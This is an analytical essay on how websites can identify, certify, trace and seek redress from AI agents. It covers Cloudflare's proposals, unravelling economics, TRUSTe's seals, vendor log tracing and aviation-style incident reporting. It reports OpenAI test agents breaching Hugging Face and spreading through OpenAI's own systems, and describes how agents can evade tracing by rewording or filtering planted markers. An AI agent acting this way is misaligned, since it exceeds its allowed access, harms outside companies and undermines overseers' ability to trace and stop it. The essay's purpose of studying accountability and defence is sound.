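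Card networks also have influence that traffic filters lack. A shopping agent may be able to read a page unrecognised, but it still needs a way to pay, which makes it natural to bundle identification with the payment credential.

The card networks' earlier HTTPS requirement did little for websites that took no payments, and the same limit probably applies here. An agent can read news or compare prices without a card. Page requests slowed the pottery's server, and most of them came before any order. Card networks might therefore drive high adoption at checkout while much of the browsing before it remains anonymous.

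### Cloudflare's case for identifying users

When millions of people share a service, a signature for the whole service does not show which user's agent sent a request. If one user's agent attacks a website, blocking the service can shut out every other user, including, in Cloudflare's example, people trying to order pizza. Cloudflare therefore proposed *anonymous credentials*, which let someone prove a fact, such as being within a usage limit, without revealing who they are.

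On 4 November 2026, Cloudflare introduced controls for personal agents in *See the agents, set the terms* (2026). The next day it published a position paper by Bryan Becker, *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026). The paper focuses on agents hosted away from the user's device, such as Meta's Muse, and lists 14 problems they create for website operators.

Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, gives three examples of these problems: disputed purchases, abused passwords and articles read without anyone viewing an advertisement. In each case, a website that once dealt directly with a person now deals only with the agent. Becker argues that agents should not change the business relationship between a site and its user, or either party's duties to keep the other secure. Websites should be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable"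 someone who uses an agent, as they could if that person visited directly.

The *Hashed User ID* is one attempt to make this possible. A *hash* is a code computed from some data, such as an account name, that need not reveal the data. The ID lets a website act against one account on a shared agent service, so the pottery could block the café owner's account without blocking everyone else who uses the same shopping agent. Honest users would also be less likely to lose access because of a stranger's bad behaviour.

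An ID like this has the same privacy drawbacks as any other lasting identifier. Using a different ID for each site would stop websites from combining their records but still let each one block a repeat offender.

Becker also announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take this work to standards bodies. Rijo notes that its members are unnamed. This makes it hard to tell whether agent developers support the plan or whether the coalition mainly represents websites and the companies that serve them.

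Cloudflare sells the controls it argues for. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) offers website owners tools to see agents, decide which ones get in and charge them. In August, the company also announced an identity tool and a wallet for shopping agents. It would profit if more websites and agents relied on an intermediary to recognise each other.

The 14 problems can still cause real losses, such as when a shop loses a disputed payment. But a list of problems doesn't show how large each one is, or how much websites earn from customers who arrive through agents. The principle behind the paper also favours existing arrangements. Someone may use a shopping agent to avoid the advertisements and upselling of a direct visit, and it is not obvious that the website has a right to keep advertising and upselling to them.

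### Who gets onto the list

A signature works without Cloudflare's approval, but an agent may need that approval to get favourable treatment on Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires bots to identify themselves honestly and not behave abusively. Developers apply through a form. If Cloudflare rejects an application, its dashboard does not show why, so the developer has to ask the support team.

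Agent Community describes Cloudflare's programme as centralised, and says it admits only agents with enough traffic and removes those that become inactive. It calls this both quality control for Cloudflare's customers and gatekeeping for the wider web. Agent Community maintains its own protocol, so it has some interest in criticising the programme, but its description seems fair.

Cloudflare's announcement with the card networks said that agents built with Cloudflare's software kit would soon be able to use the networks' protocols to shop at millions of merchants. A company that supplies agents and also decides which agents to trust has a motive to favour its own customers, though that is not evidence that Cloudflare has done so. Publishing rejection rates and reasons would make favouritism easier to detect, particularly if the figures separated Cloudflare's customers from everyone else.

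Website owners can override Cloudflare's choices, which limits the danger. But they are less likely to unblock an obscure developer's agent than OpenAI's, because they would notice if OpenAI's were missing.

The signing technology itself should help small companies. Meunier and Major point out that the older method of buying dedicated network addresses is expensive and needs specialist knowledge, while a signature needs only keys and somewhere to publish them. The approval process may take away some of this advantage, because a new developer might need to be on the approved list to get the traffic required for approval.

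As a rough illustration from the model, suppose half of websites check, D is 7 and U is 5, so recognition is worth 3 to a deployer and costs 2. If websites treat a signed but unlisted agent like an unsigned one, signing is worthwhile only if the deployer's agent has more than a two-thirds chance of approval. A start-up may be less confident than an established company that its agent's chances are that high.

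Feedbagel's *Cloudflare's Signed Agents System Criticized as Internet Gatekeeping* summarises the argument of one critic, who calls a list run by one company "vendor approval" rather than an internet protocol. That description fits the list better than the signatures, which any website can check directly. Akamai also has a bot directory.

But a developer who uses the same signature everywhere still has to persuade each gatekeeper separately, because Meunier and Major define no way for one website to share its assessment of an agent with another. Several competing lists would reduce Cloudflare's power, but developers would have to submit more applications, which is easier for large developers.

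Knowing which service sent a request does not show that the request is harmless, as Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity*. Cloudflare largely agrees. Its *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) introduced continuing checks on whether verified bots obey robots.txt and respond properly to requests to slow down.

These checks would probably have caught the mug-buying agent's page requests if it was on the list and ignored the pottery's signals. They would not have caught the order for four hundred mugs, because the agent made that request properly and only the quantity was wrong. In such cases, identifying the agent helps mainly by letting the pottery know where to complain.

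A record of bad conduct also matters only if the developer cannot easily escape it. Meunier and Major acknowledge that a service can abandon its address for a new one. A gatekeeper can discourage this by distrusting new addresses, but that also makes entry harder for honest newcomers. A reasonable compromise would be to let new services in at a low request rate and raise the limit as they behave well. An abuser would then gain little from each new address, and a small developer could build a record without already having an established business.

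## Agents that never identify themselves

Approval lists and low starting limits only influence developers who want websites to recognise their agents, and scammers want to avoid recognition. If the agents that stay anonymous also do most of the harm, even near-universal use of IDs would hardly reduce it.

In the adoption model, checking is worth 10 to a website if every agent identifies itself. Suppose one agent in five never does, and these agents cause 80% of the harm that checking is meant to reduce. Even if all the others identify themselves, checking addresses only a fifth of the harm, so it is worth 2. That is less than the 3 it costs a pottery to run its own checks. A pottery behind a proxy pays only 0.3, so it would keep checking, but its net gain would be 1.7 instead of 9.7.

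That split may be too pessimistic. Chocron and colleagues expect most harmful agent behaviour in the near term to be unintentional, because many new deployers won't be skilled enough to foresee what their agents might do. They give no figures, but if they are right, a lot of the harm will come from ordinary products like the café owner's, whose developers could be persuaded to identify them. But an amateur who writes a faulty agent at home probably won't think to give it an ID.

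### Why silence could become a bad sign

There is an argument that voluntary identification should eventually reach almost everyone. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that each box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing but may not lie. A seller with seven apples would write "at least seven" rather than "at least six", because it would fetch a higher price. Buyers therefore conclude that a box labelled "at least six" holds exactly six and that an unlabelled box is empty, so the seller does best by stating the true number.

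*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything hidden is very bad news, so the salesman reveals everything. Economists call this *unravelling* because staying silent stops being safe for one seller after another.

The pool of unidentified agents could unravel in the same way. Suppose the pottery opens an entrance for agents only, and 100 agents use it, in five groups of 20. Each visit costs the pottery 0p in server time and disputed orders for the first group, 10p for the second, and so on up to 40p for the fifth. (These numbers are invented.) An ID lets the pottery look up an agent's record and charge it exactly what its visits cost. Agents without an ID all pay the average cost of a visit by the agents that remain unidentified.

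| Round | Charge without an ID | Agents that now save money by identifying themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20p | Those that cost 0p and 10p |
| 2 | 30p | Those that cost 20p |
| 3 | 35p | Those that cost 30p |
| 4 | 40p | None, since only the 40p agents are left |

When the better agents identify themselves, those that remain unidentified are worse on average. In the adoption model, U, the penalty on unidentified agents, therefore rises automatically as more agents identify themselves.

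Unravelling depends on disclosure being almost free, but identifying an agent isn't. If it costs 8p a visit, the 30p agents would pay 38p with an ID and 35p without one, so they stay anonymous. Unravelling then stops, and the 40 most harmful agents remain unidentified.

### People and ordinary software in the same pool

Milgrom's result also requires the buyer to notice when the salesman is withholding something. Most visitors to the pottery's main website are people, and some are ordinary programs such as feed readers. None of these have an agent ID to show, so the pottery can't tell from a missing ID that a visitor is withholding one.

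If 900 harmless visitors of this kind join the 100 agents, the average cost of an unidentified visitor falls to 2p. The agents that cost nothing each save 2p by identifying themselves, and once they leave the unidentified group, the average rises only to 2.04p. An agent that costs 10p would then pay about five times as much with an ID as without one. Eighty of the 100 agents therefore stay anonymous, even if identification is free.

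A real shop would probably refuse unidentified visitors instead of charging them. If the pottery earns 25p from an average visit before these costs, turning away all 980 would lose it £245 and save it £20. At the agents-only entrance, however, refusal becomes worthwhile in the second round, when an unidentified agent costs 30p on average.

Better detection restores some of the pressure on agents to identify themselves. Suppose the pottery installs software that flags 90% of unidentified agents and, by mistake, 2% of other visitors, and it charges only the visitors it flags. The charge starts at 20p. The 10p agents now save money by identifying themselves, and the 20p agents save a fraction of a penny. The 30p and 40p agents still do better by staying unidentified, and 18 harmless visitors pay for damage they didn't cause. The 90% detection rate is also optimistic, since the most harmful agents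 have the most reason to avoid detection, and some unsigned agents did avoid it in Fayolle and colleagues' tests.

People may not draw the right conclusion from silence even when they could. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the receiving players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The operator of a large website gets plenty of feedback, so it may learn faster than someone deciding whether to answer a single message from a stranger's agent.

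Unravelling therefore seems most likely at entry points that only agents use, such as a checkout built for agents. Harmful agents can avoid these entry points by using the same pages as people.

### Agents with nobody to issue them an ID

Some agents are anonymous because nobody can give them an identity. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report commissioned by Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when agents from different organisations deal with each other. They find that on the open internet, a commercial platform can issue IDs to its own agents, but self-hosted agents, which people run on machines they control, have no comparable issuer. Platforms have no incentive to issue IDs to agents they don't control, and no participant can compel the others to carry one. A large share of agents have no identity that anyone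 can verify.

Self-hosting is no longer niche. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, came out in January 2026 and soon became the fastest-growing project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its users can have good reasons for running their own agents, including privacy.

In principle, these users could sign their agents' requests with keys that they publish on their own domains. But the signature would only link a request to a domain that the website's operator had never heard of and that nobody vouched for.

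Reid and colleagues compare this gap to one on the web that Let's Encrypt closed by issuing the certificates that HTTPS needs, free and automatically, to almost any website. No such issuer exists for agents. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body might take on the job with government funding, but none has.

A free ID issuer would lower c, the cost of identifying an agent, which would help honest amateurs. It would do less to stop dishonest ones, who could get a new ID after every complaint or use hundreds at once to praise themselves in a reputation system. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. Counting agents is therefore a poor way to count independent opinions, though the figures don't prove abuse, since one person may run many agents for good reasons.

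An issuer could prevent this by tying every ID to a person and allowing each person only one underlying credential. It would have to check official documents or phone numbers, which is slow and leaves it with a register of who runs which agents. It would also need a way to cancel IDs. Reid and colleagues note that decentralised systems usually avoid the need for cancellation by making credentials expire quickly, which does not suit an agent that runs for months.

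### When the wrong agents seek certificates

In Grossman's example, buyers learn what they want to know from the label. The pottery learns much less from an agent's name unless the agent already has a record. A certifier could fill that gap by vouching for the agent's behaviour, but the wrong agents may apply. In *adverse selection*, an offer tends to attract the people the other side least wants, as when people in poor health are keenest to buy health insurance.

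Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe's seals as a warning, and the case is well measured. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million popular websites using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the messages each address received. It also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and check for spyware. BBBOnLine, in the table below, ran a competing privacy seal.

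| Websites | Number | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Most sites with TRUSTe's seal were trustworthy, but the seal should have made visitors slightly more suspicious, because 0.38% of untrustworthy sites carried it, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail a test.

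Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's tests also covered things that TRUSTe's rules did not. TRUSTe did not limit how much email a site could send, and a tester who gave an address to one certified site, Maxmoolah, received 485 different messages a week. TRUSTe may therefore have applied its own rules correctly. But visitors seem to have treated the seal as a general sign of good conduct, and for that purpose it was misleading.

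TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something before being certified. Both claims could be true without contradicting the result, because a certifier can turn some applicants away and still be choosing from a worse-than-average group. Edelman (2006) accepted one correction, that two of the four sites he had singled out no longer held the seal.

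TRUSTe had little reason to be strict because it charged the sites it certified, up to $7,999 a year. It relied mainly on the sites' own assessments. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints and decided that none required a member to change anything. By one report's count, it revoked two certificates in its first ten years.

The seal was also more reliable at first. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. (These figures include members too obscure for the main comparison.) Edelman applied recent ratings to the earlier lists, so the trend reflects which sites joined, not how their behaviour changed. He suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, that worse sites could then benefit from it by buying the seal, and that visitors were slow to notice. Agent certificates could decline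 in the same way if a few well-known companies make them credible and the certifier then needs more customers.

BBBOnLine apparently avoided adverse selection by investigating applicants, who had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. But only three of its member sites were untrustworthy, so its better score could be luck. It was also slow, issued only 631 certificates, and later stopped accepting new applicants.

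Checking by hand may be too slow for agents as well, but SiteAdvisor's software checked half a million websites. A certifier of agents could set up imitation shops and test whether an agent slows down on request. It should repeat the test without warning, because a developer can change an agent the day after it passes. It should also charge the same fee whether or not the agent passes, or charge the websites that rely on its certifications instead. Edelman would let regulators publish complaints about certified companies and make a careless certifier liable for its worst mistakes.

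Grossman offers another way to reveal quality that is hard to inspect. A car buyer can't easily judge how well the manufacturer built the engine, but anyone can see when the car breaks down, so the manufacturer can promise to pay for breakdowns. A developer could likewise deposit money that goes to any website its agent overloads. This would cost careless developers more than careful ones, which is the opposite of how TRUSTe's seal worked.

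### Tracing an agent through its model vendor

None of this works on a deployer who avoids IDs and certificates. Chocron and colleagues' proposed tracing method might work, because it requires the model vendor to take part but not the deployer or the developer.

To trace the flood of requests to the pottery's stock page, an authorised body would plant an invented product name there and note when the agent next loads the page. It would then send the name and a narrow time window to every participating vendor, since it doesn't know which one the agent uses. If the name appears in a vendor's logs, the vendor can see which account it came through and can warn the customer, or slow or suspend the account. The vendor can also send the match to the authorised body for an investigation.

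The body has to put the phrase where the agent will read it. That is easy when an agent keeps reloading one page, but harder when a scam agent moves from victim to victim and someone has to guess who is next. The experiments did not test such guesses much. A single visit might still be traceable afterwards, because any string that is unique within the time window can serve as the phrase. An order confirmation number that the pottery had already shown the agent could be enough if the vendor still had its logs.

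When nobody tried to interfere, matching exact phrases found nearly every marked session, with almost no false matches. But the phrases can be lost if an agent summarises a page before its model sees it, or if a deployer who wants to avoid tracing uses software to reword everything.

For those cases, the team plants several ordinary features at once, such as the purpose of a web page or the mood of a caller. Any one of these features appears in many sessions, but few sessions contain the same combination within the same few moments. The hardest tests used an agent that was trying to break into practice websites. The detection software looked for at least five of seven planted features. It found every marked session when nothing interfered, and 84% when another program rewrote the pages to disguise features from a published list.

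It also matched nearly 4% of sessions that nobody had marked. At that rate, 10,000 sessions in the window would produce about 380 false matches, so a match is a reason to investigate but not proof. Chocron and colleagues likewise treat the result as a ranked list for a person to review.

They also argue that evasion hurts the evader, because removing the planted material removes things the agent needs. In one test, an agent with a filter for planted phrases solved 9% of its challenges, down from 51%. The evidence is weaker for planted features. Even without a filter, the agent solved between 21% and 50% of challenges on pages with these features, compared with 46% on unmarked pages, so it is hard to tell how much of any drop the evasion caused.

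The searches seem to require little computing, since the work depends on how many sessions were running in the window, not on how many years of logs the vendor keeps. A simple text search can find exact phrases. Finding features requires running a small classifier on each session, but vendors already run similar software to catch misuse.

### What vendors would gain or lose

Unlike agent IDs, tracing isn't held back by adopters waiting for each other. The first vendor to join can trace its own customers' agents straight away, even if no other vendor follows. A handful of companies host the most capable models, so a few members would cover a large share of agents.

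A vendor would learn about harm that doesn't appear in its own logs, such as the flood of page requests from the mug-buying agent. With a match, the vendor could ask its customer to fix the agent before a website blocks all traffic from the same service.

But most of the benefit goes to the pottery, which isn't the vendor's customer. The vendor has to review requests, keep recent data searchable and deal with false matches. Warning an innocent customer is embarrassing, and suspending one could shut down a business that relies on its agent.

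Confidentiality could be a larger obstacle. Some companies will dislike letting an outsider trigger a search of their logs, even though the search takes place inside the vendor's systems and the authorised body sees nothing from unrelated sessions. If only some vendors join, these companies can move to one that hasn't, and so can scammers. Vendors that stay out might then attract the worst customers, much as TRUSTe did, but they would also earn fees from the customers who switch. A rule that made vendors pay for harm caused by untraceable agents would reduce the incentive to stay out.

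Other people could abuse tracing too. A retailer might use it to identify the journalist behind a price-checking agent, or to find the users of a shopping agent it dislikes. Chocron and colleagues propose accepting requests only from bodies with proper standing, recording every request, and having the vendor review each one before revealing a name. These safeguards make the system slower and more expensive, but without them vendors would have a good reason to refuse.

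Widespread tracing might also make voluntary identification more attractive. In the adoption model, E is the liability a deployer takes on by making itself traceable. If E is 2, with the other values from the original example, identifying an agent is worthwhile only once 80% of websites check. But if vendors could trace half of the unidentified agents, leaving an agent unidentified would avoid only half of that liability. E would fall to 1 and the threshold to 60%.

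### Models on the deployer's own hardware

Tracing fails completely when the model runs on the deployer's own machine, because no vendor receives the planted text. Someone who runs only the agent locally, such as OpenClaw on a home computer, still sends every decision to a vendor's model, and that vendor has the logs. Open-source models can also leave logs with a vendor, since many people pay a company to run one for them.

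| Where the agent software runs | Where the model runs | Natural issuer of an ID | Traceable through a vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | Vendor's servers | The developer | Yes, if the vendor takes part |
| Deployer's machine | Vendor's servers | None | Yes, if the vendor takes part |
| Deployer's machine | Deployer's machine | None | No |

Chocron and colleagues think that many attackers will keep using vendors because vendors have the best models. They point to a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on about thirty targets. In another case, one person reportedly used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. Both attackers had the skill to run their own systems but used hosted models.

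The assumption that attackers will use vendors' models is reasonable for difficult attacks, but it probably won't hold for simpler ones. Flooding a website or sending thousands of abusive messages doesn't require the best model available, and the models that people can run at home keep improving. If vendor tracing works well, it will also give attackers a new reason to switch to models they run themselves.

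When nobody can trace an agent, counterparties have to rely on protections that don't depend on knowing who is visiting. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to treat unknown agents as untrusted and to limit in advance the losses any one of them can cause. The pottery could cap how often any visitor reloads a page, and ask for a deposit on any order above a hundred mugs. The café owner's agent would trigger both rules, and a person who typed an extra zero by mistake would also be asked for a deposit.

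## Incentives to report and reverse harm

Caps and deposits limit the harm an unknown agent can do to the pottery, but they can't repair the harm that still occurs. Repairs often depend on someone who did not suffer the harm. The pottery loses customers because of the flood of page requests, but the developer is the one who can fix the fault behind it. The café owner wants to cancel the order for four hundred mugs, but the pottery has to agree and would lose the sale.

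| Remedy | Who can act | What acting costs them | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Whoever caused or noticed the harm | Staff time, bad publicity, possible claims | Other companies and their users |
| Stopping an agent | Deployer, developer or model vendor | Interrupted work, an annoyed customer | The counterparty |
| Rollback of an order | Counterparty, sometimes a bank | A lost sale and the work of unwinding it | The deployer |

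Websites also have less reason to check an agent's identity if nobody acts on their complaints. In the adoption model, the value of checking to a website, V, is 10 when every agent identifies itself. Suppose half of that value comes from getting problems stopped or put right. If developers act on only half of the complaints they receive, V falls to 7.5, and the share of agents that must identify themselves before checking is worthwhile rises from 30% to 40%. If developers ignore every complaint, that share rises to 60%.

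### A week to find the culprit

In the July 2026 intrusion, agents run by OpenAI harmed Hugging Face. The attack ended on 13 July, but the companies did not realise until 20 July that they were investigating the same event. Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous agent in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but did not know which model it ran on. OpenAI (2026) identified itself five days later. OpenAI's later technical report describes most of the steps in between.

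| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, having reported it to law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI to its own test agents, but it sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacts the company |
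| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, uses a conference talk by OpenAI to date the first contact to 16 July. He also highlights the moment of discovery, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them.

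The companies were therefore in touch within about a day of the disclosure, but they lacked a routine way to compare clues. A directory of security contacts would not have helped much, because OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents. By 20 July, Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used for storage. If they already had those clues on 16 July, they could have sent them to the security teams of all the large AI companies, along with coded versions of the stolen credentials. OpenAI might then have found the match three or four days sooner.

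Vendor-side tracing, which searches a model vendor's logs for text that an agent has read, might also have worked, but only if it covered the vendors' own experiments. These agents were part of an internal test and had no customer account.

A faster match would have come too late to prevent the damage at Hugging Face, but OpenAI had more to gain from one. On 19 July its test agents were still gaining access to more of its own systems, and with a faster match it might have shut the tests down before then. OpenAI also found that the agents had used accounts on four other services, whose owners could have been warned earlier. An AI company might therefore join a shared channel out of self-interest, even if it expected other companies to ask most of the questions.

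Victims also need a reason to use the reporting channel, and help with their investigation could be one. Hugging Face, for example, had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted security teams access to its models. A reporting channel could verify victims and arrange such access on the first day.

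### Bad publicity and free-riding

Criticism of OpenAI continued after its disclosure. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's short update. OpenAI later published a full technical report, which included early signs on which the company had failed to act.

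Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that reporting is mostly voluntary and that companies that offer information face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. They think state law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the incident they discuss.

Still, OpenAI's openness is weak evidence that companies will admit when their agents cause harm. Hugging Face had matching evidence when OpenAI went public, so the incident would probably have come out anyway. A developer can stay quiet much more easily if the pottery's slow website is the only sign of trouble and the pottery doesn't know whose agent caused it.

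Even a developer that doesn't mind bad publicity may prefer to let others do the reporting. Suppose a report costs its author $5,000 in staff time and saves ten developers, including the author, $2,000 each. The report saves $20,000 in total, but the author loses $3,000 by writing it. Each developer therefore has an incentive to *free-ride* by reading the others' reports without writing any.

Aviation had a similar problem. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia hit a mountaintop, killing 92 people. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

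### How aviation got people to report

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and can punish pilots, started a reporting programme in 1975. Most aviation organisations opposed it (Eisenbraun, 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*). Pilots and others who had helped with an earlier FAA study of near misses believed the agency had manipulated or left out their data. In April 1976 the FAA handed the collection of reports to NASA, the space agency, which could not punish anyone. The new scheme was called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

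For example, a pilot who has descended too early sends NASA a form with a detachable strip that identifies the sender. Staff pass reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the name attached. For other reports, an analyst may phone the pilot with questions. The analyst then removes all identifying details and mails the strip back as proof of filing.

The FAA agreed to two kinds of protection, which Reynard, the scheme's director, explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. *Use immunity* means that the FAA cannot use the report against the pilot. *Transactional immunity* means that it waives the penalty even if it learns of the violation another way. Reynard thought a scheme might succeed without transactional immunity, but he considered use immunity essential. He also thought that most people would stop reporting if they saw no results, so NASA sends everyone who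 reports a thank-you letter and its latest safety newsletter.

The scheme's designers planned for 2,000 reports a year and received over 5,000. NASA now usually gets more than 10,000 a month.

A later change for air traffic controllers suggests that reporting depends on more than protection from punishment. *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012) shows that controllers sent ASRS at most 1,689 reports in any year from 2001 to 2011. In 2010, the first full year in which ASRS received copies of reports from a newer non-punitive programme, that programme supplied 8,474. ASRS had already offered controllers confidentiality and limited immunity, so something else must account for much of the difference. The newer programme had a labour agreement behind it and local committees that investigated and resolved reports, and either could have persuaded controllers that reporting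 was safe and worth the trouble.

More reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. NASA itself says the number of accidents prevented is unknowable. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, examined the FAA's separate count of near collisions and found it a poor guide to risk. Reports rose in the mid-1980s, yet 1985 had the second-lowest number of mid-air collisions in twenty years. The FAA had also cited falling counts as a sign of safety while its database was missing many reports. It later raised its 1984 count from 299 to 589.

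How people acted on the reports is better evidence. NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, and Eisenbraun mentions an early one that led a major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slippery when wet.

In 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, but by its own count immunity blocked another 116. A congressman who reviewed the blocked cases replied that over a quarter had failed because the FAA did not, or could not, ask NASA about them in time. At least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. A compromise in 1979 limited immunity to the person who filed the report and let the FAA record a violation without imposing a penalty. The FAA still offers limited immunity to people who report within ten days.

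### What would carry over to agents

A confidential reporting scheme would offer AI developers less than it offers pilots. Pilots value immunity because the FAA can suspend their certificates, but developers don't need a certificate to release an agent. Pilots also share the danger because they are on the plane, while a developer can lose interest in a fault that harms only other businesses.

A scheme like ASRS could have handled the warnings that came before the Hugging Face intrusion, though not the intrusion itself, because ASRS passes accidents to investigators. On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's staff to discover agents misbehaving in the same kind of test, and on 5 July they took a compromised system offline after another alert. Tests resumed on 7 July. A confidential report in June could have warned other companies running similar tests, much as a report from the first airline might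 have warned TWA.

Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise their reports and combine several into one. This should reduce embarrassment, but so few companies build the most capable models that readers might guess the source anyway. Reports from small agent developers would be harder to trace.

False reports are likely to be a bigger problem than they were in aviation. A shop could falsely accuse a rival's agent, or an attacker could flood investigators with invented cases to distract them from a real one. Chan and colleagues warn that agents will become better at writing convincing reports. If a scheme receives 1,000 genuine reports and 99,000 fakes, a filter that removes 99% of the fakes and keeps every genuine report still leaves 990 fakes, about half of the remaining reports.

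Chan and colleagues suggest linking each report to a real identity. Reports can still be confidential, as in the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), where NASA keeps a record of who sent each report only until an analyst has finished with it.

Some channels for reporting harm already exist. The public AI Incident Database lists press coverage of the Hugging Face case, which is useful to researchers but would not have helped the victim find the culprit on 16 July. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body, has a channel for warnings about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, defines the threats as attempts to access or manipulate AI models, which does not obviously cover an attack by a model on an outside company. The slides also warn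 against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger legal reporting duties, presumably because companies would then share less.

### Asking someone to stop an agent

While its website is struggling, the pottery needs someone to stop the agent more than it needs a report. The café owner could stop it but may not know anything is wrong. The developer could also stop it but might annoy a paying customer.

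Suppose the agent costs the pottery £50 an hour, and pausing it for that hour costs the developer £5 in refunds and complaints. Pausing is better overall, but the developer loses £5 by pausing and nothing by ignoring the request. If the developer had to bear a fifth of the harm, ignoring a genuine request would cost it £10, so it would pause the agent.

But the developer can't be sure that the request is genuine, since a competitor might want to disable a customer's agent during a sale. With those numbers, pausing is worthwhile only if the developer thinks the request is more than 50% likely to be genuine. Slowing the agent down might cost only £1. If that prevented nearly all the harm, it would be worthwhile whenever the likelihood was above 10%. Developers could therefore respond to strangers with mild measures and pause agents only for people they can verify.

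Recognising when to stop is difficult even inside one company. After the alert on 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between an alert and the first steps to stop the active tests. An outsider asking OpenAI to stop an agent would have had much less to work with than the company, which had its own logs and security staff. According to the NIST workshop slides, a duty to report is no substitute for the ability to respond.

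Another approach is to tell the deployer sooner. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, recommends sending people a receipt for what an agent did in their name, so that they can stop it or challenge the result. The café owner has a strong reason to act on a receipt for four hundred mugs. A receipt would help less with the page requests, because the pottery does not know where to send it.

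If an agent runs entirely on the deployer's own machine, no developer or vendor can stop it. Chan and colleagues leave open who should respond in such cases, but they expect reports from counterparties to be especially useful because no intermediary monitors the agent.

### Why merchants resist rollbacks

A cancellation costs the pottery more than the lost profit. Suppose it earns £5 on a typical order from an agent, but loses £15 on packing, postage and restocking if the buyer sends the order back. It breaks even when buyers reverse a quarter of their orders. At a steady rate of 10%, it would earn an average of £3 an order, which it could plan around.

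A cancellation rate that varies a lot would be harder to manage. If agents' buyers cancel 2% of orders one month and 40% the next, the pottery can't tell how many mugs to make. A short cancellation period would help. If the pottery packs its orders every evening, it would lose little by letting buyers cancel until then, and the café owner would have most of a day to notice the mistake.

Easy rollbacks can also cause *moral hazard*, in which people take less care because someone else pays for their mistakes. Suppose checking an agent's order takes £1 worth of the user's time and cuts the chance of a £100 mistake from 4% to 1%. Checking prevents £3 of losses on average, so it is worthwhile for the user only if they bear more than a third of any loss.

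| What the user pays for a mistake | Expected saving from checking | Worth £1 of time? |
|---|---|---|
| £100 (no rollback) | £3.00 | Yes |
| £40 | £1.20 | Yes |
| £20 | £0.60 | No |
| Nothing (free rollback) | £0 | No |

Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing two tools from insurance. A *premium* is a fee that users pay for cover whether or not anything goes wrong, while a *deductible* is the part of each loss that they pay themselves. A flat premium raises money to compensate merchants but does not make users more careful, because careful and careless users pay the same. A deductible does make users more careful if it is large enough, which in this example means more than about £33.

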